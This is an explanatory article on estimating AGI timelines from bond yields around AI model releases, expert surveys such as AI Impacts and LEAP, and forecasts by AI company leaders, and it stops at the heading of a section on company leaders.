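Long-term bond yields should rise well before AGI arrives if investors expect it. If they were certain that growth would jump to 30% in 20 years, a 30-year bond would have to yield about 12% a year, roughly the average of 20 years at 2% and ten years at 31%.

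Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues looked at inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Using forecasts for 89 countries, they also found that real rates were higher when professional forecasters expected more growth. But these data cover only a few decades and ordinary changes in growth, and nobody has seen how bonds behave when people expect growth of 30%.

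### How much a low interest rate rules out

In January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

"Unlikely" can still mean a substantial chance. Suppose a bond pays $100 after inflation in 30 years, and investors who rule out transformative AI want a real return of 2%. They will pay $55.21 for it. If they come to believe there is a 10% chance that money will be worthless by then, because everyone is either dead or so rich that $100 doesn't matter, the fair price falls to 90% of $55.21, or $49.69. That raises the yield to only 2.36%. Even a 50% chance would raise it to only about 4.4%.

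A low real rate is therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI within 30 years, but it doesn't reliably show whether they put the chance at zero or 10%. Government borrowing or a change in the population's age could easily cause the 0.36-point difference in rates between those two cases.

A minority of investors would also struggle to correct the market. Someone who is sure that AI will transform the world in 2040 could bet on higher interest rates, but a payout in 2040 is no use to them if they are dead or extremely rich by then. The bet therefore depends on other investors changing their minds sooner, as well as on being right about AI. If the yield on the bond above rose from 2% to 4% next year, its price would fall by about 44%, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit while money still mattered.

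The theory has exceptions too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes different forms. Chow and colleagues accept that growth that brings new goods might not raise rates. If AI kept inventing things people badly wanted, such as drugs that added decades to life, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they became. Growth might also not raise rates if people care mainly about having more than their neighbours, since everyone would get richer together.

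Transformative AI also differs from AGI as it is usually defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) point out in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that AI which does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less is a much higher bar than superhuman AGI that is too expensive to use widely. An investor could therefore expect superhuman but expensive AGI next year and see no reason to sell bonds.

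### Bond yields around new AI models

Interest rates depend on so many things that the effect of AI is hard to isolate. An event study instead measures how prices change around the dates of relevant news. Any one date may coincide with an election or a bank failure, but over many dates the effects of unrelated news should roughly cancel out.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) around releases of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. It tracks yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it.

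Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release, possibly because some people had early access to the models, although something else may have been moving bonds.

In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews discussed an earlier version with 15 releases and called the direction of the result "very, very surprising". In theory, yields should have risen if new models made investors expect faster growth.

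To check whether the falls could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years, and adjusted for having tested many bonds. Over 15 trading days either side of a release, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. Over 30 days, the figure was 13%, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant. A stricter test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence for an effect is fairly good over the shorter period and weak over the longer one.

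#### Good and bad news about AI

A new model can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events. They chose a question about when a single AI system would pass a difficult Turing test, show general robotic ability and do well on several tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier after 17 of the releases and later after 13.

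Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that seemed to bring AGI closer. With the same adjustment for testing many bonds, chance would produce a result this extreme 0.7% of the time over the shorter period and 4% over the longer one. Yields did not move unusually around the other 13 releases. Over the shorter period, the size of the change in the forecast was also fairly strongly correlated with the size of the change in long-term yields.

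This makes coincidence less likely, because unrelated news would have to lower yields mainly when Metaculus forecasters were becoming more optimistic about AI. Leaving out any one release also makes little difference to the result. That includes the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which was a concern because it came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But leaving out certain combinations of two or three releases can make the result statistically insignificant.

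#### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi then calculated how much investors' beliefs would have to change to explain the falls. They used inflation-linked bonds to find the real interest rate that investors want today for lending that starts in ten years. On average, a release lowered this rate by 0.098 percentage points. Uncertainty about growth seemed to play almost no part, so they dropped the last term of the formula. If the annual risk of catastrophe also stayed the same, with risk aversion of 2:

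change in real rate = 2 × change in expected growth

−0.098 = 2 × (−0.049)

At one extreme, each release would have lowered investors' expectations of long-run annual consumption growth by 0.049 points. At the other, expected growth would have stayed the same and investors' estimate of the annual risk of catastrophe would have fallen by 0.098 points. In this model, "catastrophe" also covers a future so abundant that nobody needs savings, because a bond would be equally useless then.

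Both results are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. On the first reading, expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points. Consumption per person in rich countries often grows by only about 2% a year, so investors would have stopped expecting most long-run growth within three years, while investing heavily in AI. On the other reading, the annual chance of doom or abundance would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it must have been at least 2.93% at the start. That implies a chance of at least 45% over 20 years, and few bond investors can have believed it was that high in November 2022.

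Bond prices also give a reason to doubt that a lower risk of catastrophe explains everything. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after a catastrophe, so a change in the risk should affect their prices equally. But long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that expected inflation also fell.

Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the numbers are surprisingly large and that their economic model's assumptions are unrealistic. They conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because releases of new AI models move the prices of assets not directly related to AI. That conclusion is reasonable if the releases caused the falls, but it leaves open whether investors expect more growth or less.

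### Open models and the opposite result

Almost all the models in that study were closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained numbers, or weights, secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many open-weight models, including some from Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases.

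Fifteen trading days after a closed release, yields on 30-year Treasuries were 13 to 18 basis points below their trend, while after an open release they were 11 to 15 basis points above it. Across all 47 releases combined, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The fall after closed releases and the difference between the two groups held up well in further tests. The rise after open releases was less certain, and in some tests it could not be distinguished from the normal trend.

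This is a serious problem for inferring belief in AGI from bond yields. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts of AGI shifted by similar amounts around releases of both. If yields measured only how near investors thought AGI was, they should have moved in the same direction after both kinds of release. Closed models tend to be more advanced, but Björkegren found no consistent difference in yields when he divided the releases by quality or by distance from the best model available.

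He also found no clear link to the Metaculus forecasts, unlike Andrews and Farboodi. This may be partly due to the sample. If good news about open models raises yields and good news about closed models lowers them, the two effects will cancel out in a combined sample. His estimates lean this way but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their original 30, yields still fell after good news, though the result was statistically weaker.

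Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will benefit from AI. A better closed model might mean larger profits for a few companies, while a better open model might lead thousands of ordinary businesses to borrow for their own AI projects, which would raise interest rates. He doesn't test this directly. Expected inflation also explains part of his result, because yields on inflation-linked bonds moved only a little over half as much as those on ordinary bonds.

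### Other reasons for yields to fall

There are at least three ways in which good news about AI could lower yields without making investors more pessimistic about growth.

#### Unequal gains

In a model built by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, AI makes shareholders much richer and puts office workers out of jobs. The workers expect to have less money later, so they save more and accept a lower return on safe bonds. In the model's main version, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors want for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

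A year earlier, he had reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025). That paper assumes that when AI takes over people's work, each household will control a share of the automated labour that depends on its wealth at the time. In the model, expecting this competition for shares raises interest rates substantially before the technology arrives. Gains are unequal in both models, yet rates rise in one and fall in the other. So even a researcher who knew exactly what investors expected from AI would need to know a lot about who owns what before predicting bond yields.

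Farboodi told MIT Sloan that fear of job losses or gains for a few entrepreneurs could explain the falling yields, but that she and Andrews had no specific evidence for either.

#### Demand for safe assets

Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people. If news about AI raises share prices, it mostly benefits people who are already rich, and they may put some of the gains into government bonds. That would raise bond prices and lower yields. The economist Ricardo Caballero has modelled an AI boom along these lines, in which lower interest rates then help keep AI companies' valuations high. Andrews and Farboodi note that this explanation is more optimistic than Maresca's, because everyone could still expect to consume more.

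#### Safer government debt

Faster growth would also help the US government to pay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) uses official budget estimates to show that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care. Faster growth should have roughly the opposite effect. Investors who expected this might accept a lower yield because lending to the government would be safer.

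They calculate that 0.1 points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. They are less clear about how much yields would fall, giving 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. They also assume that Congress wouldn't spend the extra revenue on tax cuts, although it spent the budget surpluses of the late 1990s that way.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Investors can buy insurance against a default by the US government, and its price should fall if the debt becomes safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in this price around the releases. But they looked only at five-year insurance, and Kung and colleagues' argument is mostly about the next 30 years.

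None of these explanations accounts for why yields fall after good news about AI but don't rise after bad news. The "bad" news may not have been bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the average forecast went up slightly even around the 13 disappointing releases. This is weak evidence, because the forecast was already above 95% by late 2023 and hardly moved afterwards.

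### The limits of event studies

The sample has only 30 releases, and they are close together, with 16 in 2025 alone. If each release has a window of 61 trading days, the windows add up to 1,830 days in a period of only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the overlapping releases, but this works properly only if every release has the same typical effect, which isn't very plausible for a list that includes both GPT-4 and Grok 1.5.

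The studies also assume that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds. Andrews and Farboodi compared their results with dates of central bank meetings, inflation reports and technology conferences, and the effect of good AI news on long-term bonds still stood out. Björkegren warns that the timing of open and closed releases might differ in some way he hasn't found.

Even a perfect event study would measure changes in belief, not its level. A new model that was exactly as good as investors expected wouldn't move yields, whether they had been certain since 2022 that AGI would arrive in 2030 or thought the idea was nonsense. These studies also don't capture much of the news about AI, because it comes out between major releases, in research papers, leaks and company accounts.

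The many model releases in 2026 will help by adding data. A sharper test would be to survey a large group of bond investors before and after each release about what they expect for growth, inflation, their own income and AGI. Researchers could then see which answers move with yields, instead of inferring all four expectations from one price.

### Why share prices are a worse guide

Chow and colleagues show that the prospect of AGI has no clear effect on share prices in general. A risk of extinction would lower them. Faster growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today.

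A simple case shows how these effects compete. Suppose a share in the whole economy pays $1 next year and its payments then grow at the same rate as consumption. Its value is $1 ÷ (interest rate − growth rate). With impatience of 2% and no uncertainty or risk of catastrophe, the formula for the real rate gives these values:

| Risk aversion | Share value with 1% growth | Share value with 3% growth |
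|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $67 | $200 |
| 1 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $33 | $20 |

With risk aversion of 2, the figure Andrews and Farboodi use for bonds, faster growth makes share prices fall. A booming stock market could therefore mean either that investors expect AGI or that they don't, depending on the level of risk aversion, which economists haven't agreed on.

The evidence from share prices is also weak. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in Nvidia's shares or in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, around model releases, whether the releases were good or bad news about AI. Björkegren saw signs that shares in American technology companies did worse after open releases than after closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the results were too noisy to rely on.

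Sometimes progress in AI makes AI shares fall. DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value in one day, as investors questioned how much companies needed to spend on AI. They were probably worried that AGI would be cheaper to build and that Nvidia would sell fewer chips. A capable new model gave them little reason to think AGI was further away.

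Share prices are better for finding out which companies investors expect to gain from AI. *Generative AI and Firm Values*, by the economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, is one of several studies that use share prices or job advertisements to examine AI's effects on firms and workers. One method is to compare companies whose employees do a lot of work that ChatGPT could help with to those whose employees do little.

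Suppose the first group's shares rise by 5% more than the second group's after ChatGPT comes out. Investors probably expect ChatGPT to cut the first group's costs or increase its sales, but they could expect that from a chatbot that drafts emails and never improves. The comparison also removes anything that affects all companies equally, such as a general rise in interest rates or a risk of extinction, and those are the effects that would indicate a belief in transformative AI.

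## What surveys of experts say about the remaining distance

Economists have to infer investors' beliefs about AGI from the prices they pay, but researchers have been asking AI experts directly about human-level machines since 2009. The answers show how far away the experts think AGI is, which may be a poor guide to how much work remains.

### Before ChatGPT

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They contacted 549 people: attendees of conferences on the philosophy of AI or on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) replied. The response rate was 65% among the AGI conference-goers but only 10% among the Greek researchers, so people already interested in AGI supplied about two-fifths of the answers.

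Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent to their survey gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2040. Among the most-cited authors, the median was 2050.

AI Impacts set a harder target, since its version of HLMI covers every task. In 2016 it surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, 45 years away. AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost the same questions, and 738 people replied (about 17%). Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put the 50% year at 2059, later revised to 2060 after small changes to the data and code. The expected date had moved by only a year over six years of research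 that included the arrival of GPT-3.

### The shift after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly four months after the 2022 survey closed. In October 2023 AI Impacts ran the survey again, this time writing to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The 50% year for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the 50% year for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

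The larger sample doesn't explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. The question format doesn't explain it either, because even the estimate from the format that produces later dates was 34 years until HLMI in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

Expert opinion did move, but it's harder to say how much ChatGPT contributed. During the same 14 months, OpenAI released GPT-4, two open letters about the dangers of AI were widely signed, and governments made their first serious attempts to regulate AI. The researchers did not ask respondents why they chose their dates.

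Predictions about specific tasks hardly changed. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Some of these tasks were already expected within a few years, so their dates couldn't have moved by 13 years. But respondents in the later surveys also gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about that year, although they expected HLMI sooner. Perhaps a chatbot that could do a bit of everything changed researchers' view of AI as a whole more than their view of any one skill. That would resemble the public's reaction to fluent conversation, but nobody has tested this explanation.

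AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in the same six venues in 2023. Of these, 2,052 (10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. As a group, the respondents now gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042.

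Between the first survey and the fourth, the estimated distance to HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are the time that passed between the two surveys. The other 19 came from the expected date moving earlier than 2061, mostly between 2022 and 2023.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

#### Is a breakthrough necessary?

Some surveys ask about methods instead of dates. In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who holds this view could also expect a better approach next year, so the figure does not measure how many experts think AGI is far away.

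In a small poll by the news site Cybernews, some researchers combined these views. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the site surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that were not peer-reviewed. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible.

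In the same poll, 54 of 103 people (52.4%) said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. Since 68 thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 19 people must have held both views. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

The Cybernews poll is too small to give a precise figure for the whole field. The 22.3% is 23 people, and even if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, which they probably weren't, the true share could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%. The poll is still useful because it took place after the release of GPT-6 Astra, when OpenAI's president had just said he believed the company had reached AGI. Roughly three-quarters of the respondents did not say AGI existed.

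#### The LEAP panel

LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the panel's skilled forecasters, known as superforecasters, ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on a public forecasting site.

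The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. As the first section explained, the median expert's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and conditional median of 2050 imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%:

0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625

That is halfway between the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date of 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, but their conditional median was 2047, so their overall estimate reaches 40% three years sooner.

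Multiplying one group median by another can go badly wrong when people differ in how they combine their answers. Suppose three experts give these estimates:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The two columns have medians of 80% and 50%, as in LEAP, and the product of those medians is 40%. But the median of the experts' own overall estimates is 19%. The gap is probably smaller in the real panel, which is much larger, but a precise answer would require multiplying each person's two estimates before taking the median.

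#### The surveys side by side

The table gives the year by which each group thought its target had a 50% chance of being reached, and the distance from the survey year to that date. The LEAP date is the rough estimate above. In the Cybernews survey, 46.6% of respondents said that AGI already existed or was at most two years away, and 66% gave five years or less, so the median answer was "three to five years".

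| Survey | When | Replies (response rate) | Target | 50% year | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 | 27 years |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 (21%) | HLMI | 2061 | 45 years |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2060 | 38 years |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 | 24 years |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | HLMI | 2042 | 18 years |
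| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Not stated | AGI for desk work, at up to five times human cost | Late 2050s | About 31 years |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 (not stated) | A wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 | 3–5 years |

The LEAP experts' date is about 15 years later than the AI Impacts respondents' date for HLMI, even though a system should normally meet LEAP's definition well before it reaches HLMI. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person. The LEAP experts also answered more than a year after AI Impacts' last respondents, when AI was clearly more capable, which is another reason to expect an earlier date from them.

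Several differences could explain this. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect more obstacles than machine learning researchers do. Its question also requires that a system be commercially available and that most of the panel agree AGI exists. It's impossible to say how much each difference matters without asking the same people both questions.

### Two questions, decades apart

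AI Impacts asked one population two very similar questions, and the answers are the clearest evidence that wording affects the dates respondents give. It randomly assigned respondents to estimate either when machines could do every task (HLMI) or when they could do every occupation (full automation of labour).

| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
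| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see what would stop them from doing every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why they aren't.

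The survey paper suggests a few possible reasons why the estimate for full automation is 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those who fear a war or a ban might give a later date for full automation. But a disruption would have to be very likely, and very long, to account for 69 years. Some respondents may not have considered physical work until they read about occupations. Others may have estimated when companies would replace their workers, although the question told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their report for RAND, which describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

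The order of the questions may matter too. Before estimating when machines could do every occupation, respondents estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and the most common type they named was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. These questions probably made them think about difficult cases, while people who answered the HLMI question could think about intelligence in general.

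Neither question is obviously better. Asking about tasks may lead people to overlook work such as plumbing and surgery, while asking about occupations may lead them to focus too much on whichever job seems hardest to automate. But writers usually report the result for tasks (HLMI), which has the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only HLMI, and one also gave full automation.

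Wording can have even larger effects on estimates of very unlikely events. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, one group's estimates of the chance of human extinction were almost a million times lower when the question gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, notes in *FAQ*, a reply to the surveys' critics, that researchers have seen this effect only once. She still lists inconsistency across wordings as one of the surveys' most serious weaknesses.

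### Combining people who disagree

The published dates also don't show how much researchers disagree. In 2023 some respondents were asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%. The median answer was 20 years, but about one person in seven said seven years or less, and about as many said 50 or more. The mean was 1,310 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

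AI Impacts avoids that problem by averaging probabilities instead of years. This works reasonably well when people's views cluster around a central value, but Adamczewski found that views on full automation don't. For both 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave a probability close to zero and another gave a probability close to 100%.

If half of a group thinks full automation by 2100 has a 2% chance and the other half thinks it has a 98% chance, the average is 50%. A report that "experts give full automation a 50% chance by 2100" would describe a view none of them holds. The median doesn't help much, since a few people changing sides could move it from 2% to 98%.

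Adamczewski combined the HLMI and full-automation answers with equal weight and used medians instead of averages. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. He has very little confidence that using the median is an improvement. He recommends giving two points on the curve instead of a single year, and showing how widely respondents differ. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

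AI researchers may not realise how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher on this question. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

### Who answers

With a response rate of 10% or 15%, most of the people invited aren't in the results. If researchers who expect AGI soon are more willing to answer a survey about it, the forecast dates will be too early. In 2022, a commenter on *2022 AI expert survey results* asked whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI, had attracted a particular kind of respondent. Someone replied that there were probably no data on selection bias, and no obvious way to measure it.

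In a much fuller answer, Grace says the invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people can't easily decide whether to take part based on their views about AGI or its risks. AI Impacts pays respondents $50 and sends several reminders, which should bring in people with no special interest in the topic. In 2023 about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also tried different logos in 2022 and saw no clear effect on response rates, though she doesn't consider this a careful experiment.

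She compares the survey's response rate with that of a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited AI researchers in a similar way and got 4%. She also cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, but about 10% would be normal for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. By that standard, even the 2024 survey had about the expected response rate. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample, so her comparison of respondents with non-respondents is more useful.

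People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely as researchers in general to take part in the AI Impacts survey. They also expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so their underrepresentation makes the published date too late, though probably only slightly. If they made up 40% of the people contacted, they would make up about 34% of those who replied, and correcting for this would make an average date less than a year earlier (0.064 × 11 = 0.7). Women were also less likely to reply, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted.

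Much of Grace's defence concerns a different result, the median 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. People who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, which is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce that figure. She doesn't report the same check for HLMI dates, which researchers excited about AGI but not worried about it could affect without changing the risk estimates.

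AI Impacts' survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because it finds researchers through their publications and those companies have been publishing less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that AI would start improving itself explosively fast. This suggests that including more company researchers would make the survey's forecasts earlier. Company staff can see unreleased models, but many also own shares and work among people who share their expectations, so earlier forecasts wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

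### Old answers in new reports

The 2042 estimate appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents gave their answers. They had answered before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of one hour. By the time the estimate was published, METR had measured a model with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. Because of this delay, when Sarma and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasts in April 2026, the latest large survey available to them was the one from October 2023, and they reported its median as 2047.

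Projecting the trend won't fix this. The expected date moved by one year from 2016 to 2022, 13 years from 2022 to 2023, and five years from 2023 to 2024. Anyone who extended the first trend would have missed the 13-year shift, and anyone who extended the second would have expected the 2024 survey to put HLMI at about 2034.

LEAP is better for tracking recent changes because it publishes sooner and resurveys the same people. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are fairly small changes for nine months in which AI improved a great deal. But the question was about impact, and people can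 come to expect AGI sooner without changing their estimate of AI's impact by 2040.

Even LEAP's surveys can fall behind new results. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### Asking what the panel will say

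There is no agreed test for AGI, so the institute often asks LEAP's members to predict what the panel itself will conclude. These questions eventually get a clear answer, but the predictions are easy to misreport.

In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticised a question about three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030: slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. Respondents estimated what share of the panel would say that this scenario was the closest match to actual progress. The institute, however, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the scenario happening.

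The share of a panel that an expert expects to call AI progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability that most of the panel will do so. Suppose one expert is certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23% of the panel will call rapid and the rest moderate. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would give 23% as the expected share, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

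The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists "will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This wording is accurate but much less informative than a probability of that scenario.

The AGI question from spring 2026 avoids this mistake. Respondents estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the 80% is a probability, though it is still a prediction about opinions. If experts raise their standards as AI improves, a system could meet LEAP's definition years before most of the panel agreed that it did. The panel could also agree too early, if an impressive product persuaded them before anyone had checked its performance in every occupation.

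### Do the public expect more than the experts?

LEAP finds that the public expects slower AI progress than experts do. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of its forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. If chatbots had convinced ordinary people that AGI was near while experts knew better, surveys should find the public expecting faster progress than the experts.

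The spring 2026 results fit this pattern. Experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, superforecasters by 2028, and the public not until 2037. On the ten-point scale of AI's impact, the public averaged 7.25, almost the same as the previous summer, while the experts averaged 8.06.

Many people may still think AGI is close, because a median doesn't show what the most enthusiastic tenth of the public believes, and they may be the ones investing in AI companies or posting about them. People may also be impressed by ChatGPT without expecting it to do eight hours of programming, and most have never tried to judge whether it could. But the typical member of the public doesn't seem to be more optimistic about AI than the typical expert. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, expect much faster progress than the median LEAP expert.

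## What company leaders and forecasting groups predict, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years, but they don't all mean the same thing by it, and several of them would benefit if investors expected it soon. The table gives recent predictions, along with each forecaster's definition of AGI and interest in the matter.

| Forecaster | Stated | Prediction | Definition | Interest |
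|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | All human cognitive abilities | Chief scientist of Google's parent company; runs an AI drug company |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | Two to three years | "Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Heads Anthropic |
| Sam Altman | December 2026 | No date; faster progress through 2027 | None given | Heads OpenAI |
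| Greg Brockman | September 2026 | AGI arrives "about this time" | None given | President of OpenAI |
| Alex Turner | Late 2026 | Superintelligence in 12 to 18 months | None given | Formerly at Google DeepMind |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coding in the 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 | AI that can do all coding by itself, then AI far beyond people | Research group with a famous scenario to defend |
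| Metaculus | February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Four tests, one of them in robotics | Volunteers, probably keen on AI |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | No date; language models won't get there | Human-level intelligence | Has proposed a rival design |
| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | No date; AGI has not arrived | Ten criteria | Long-standing critic of language models |

### What company leaders say

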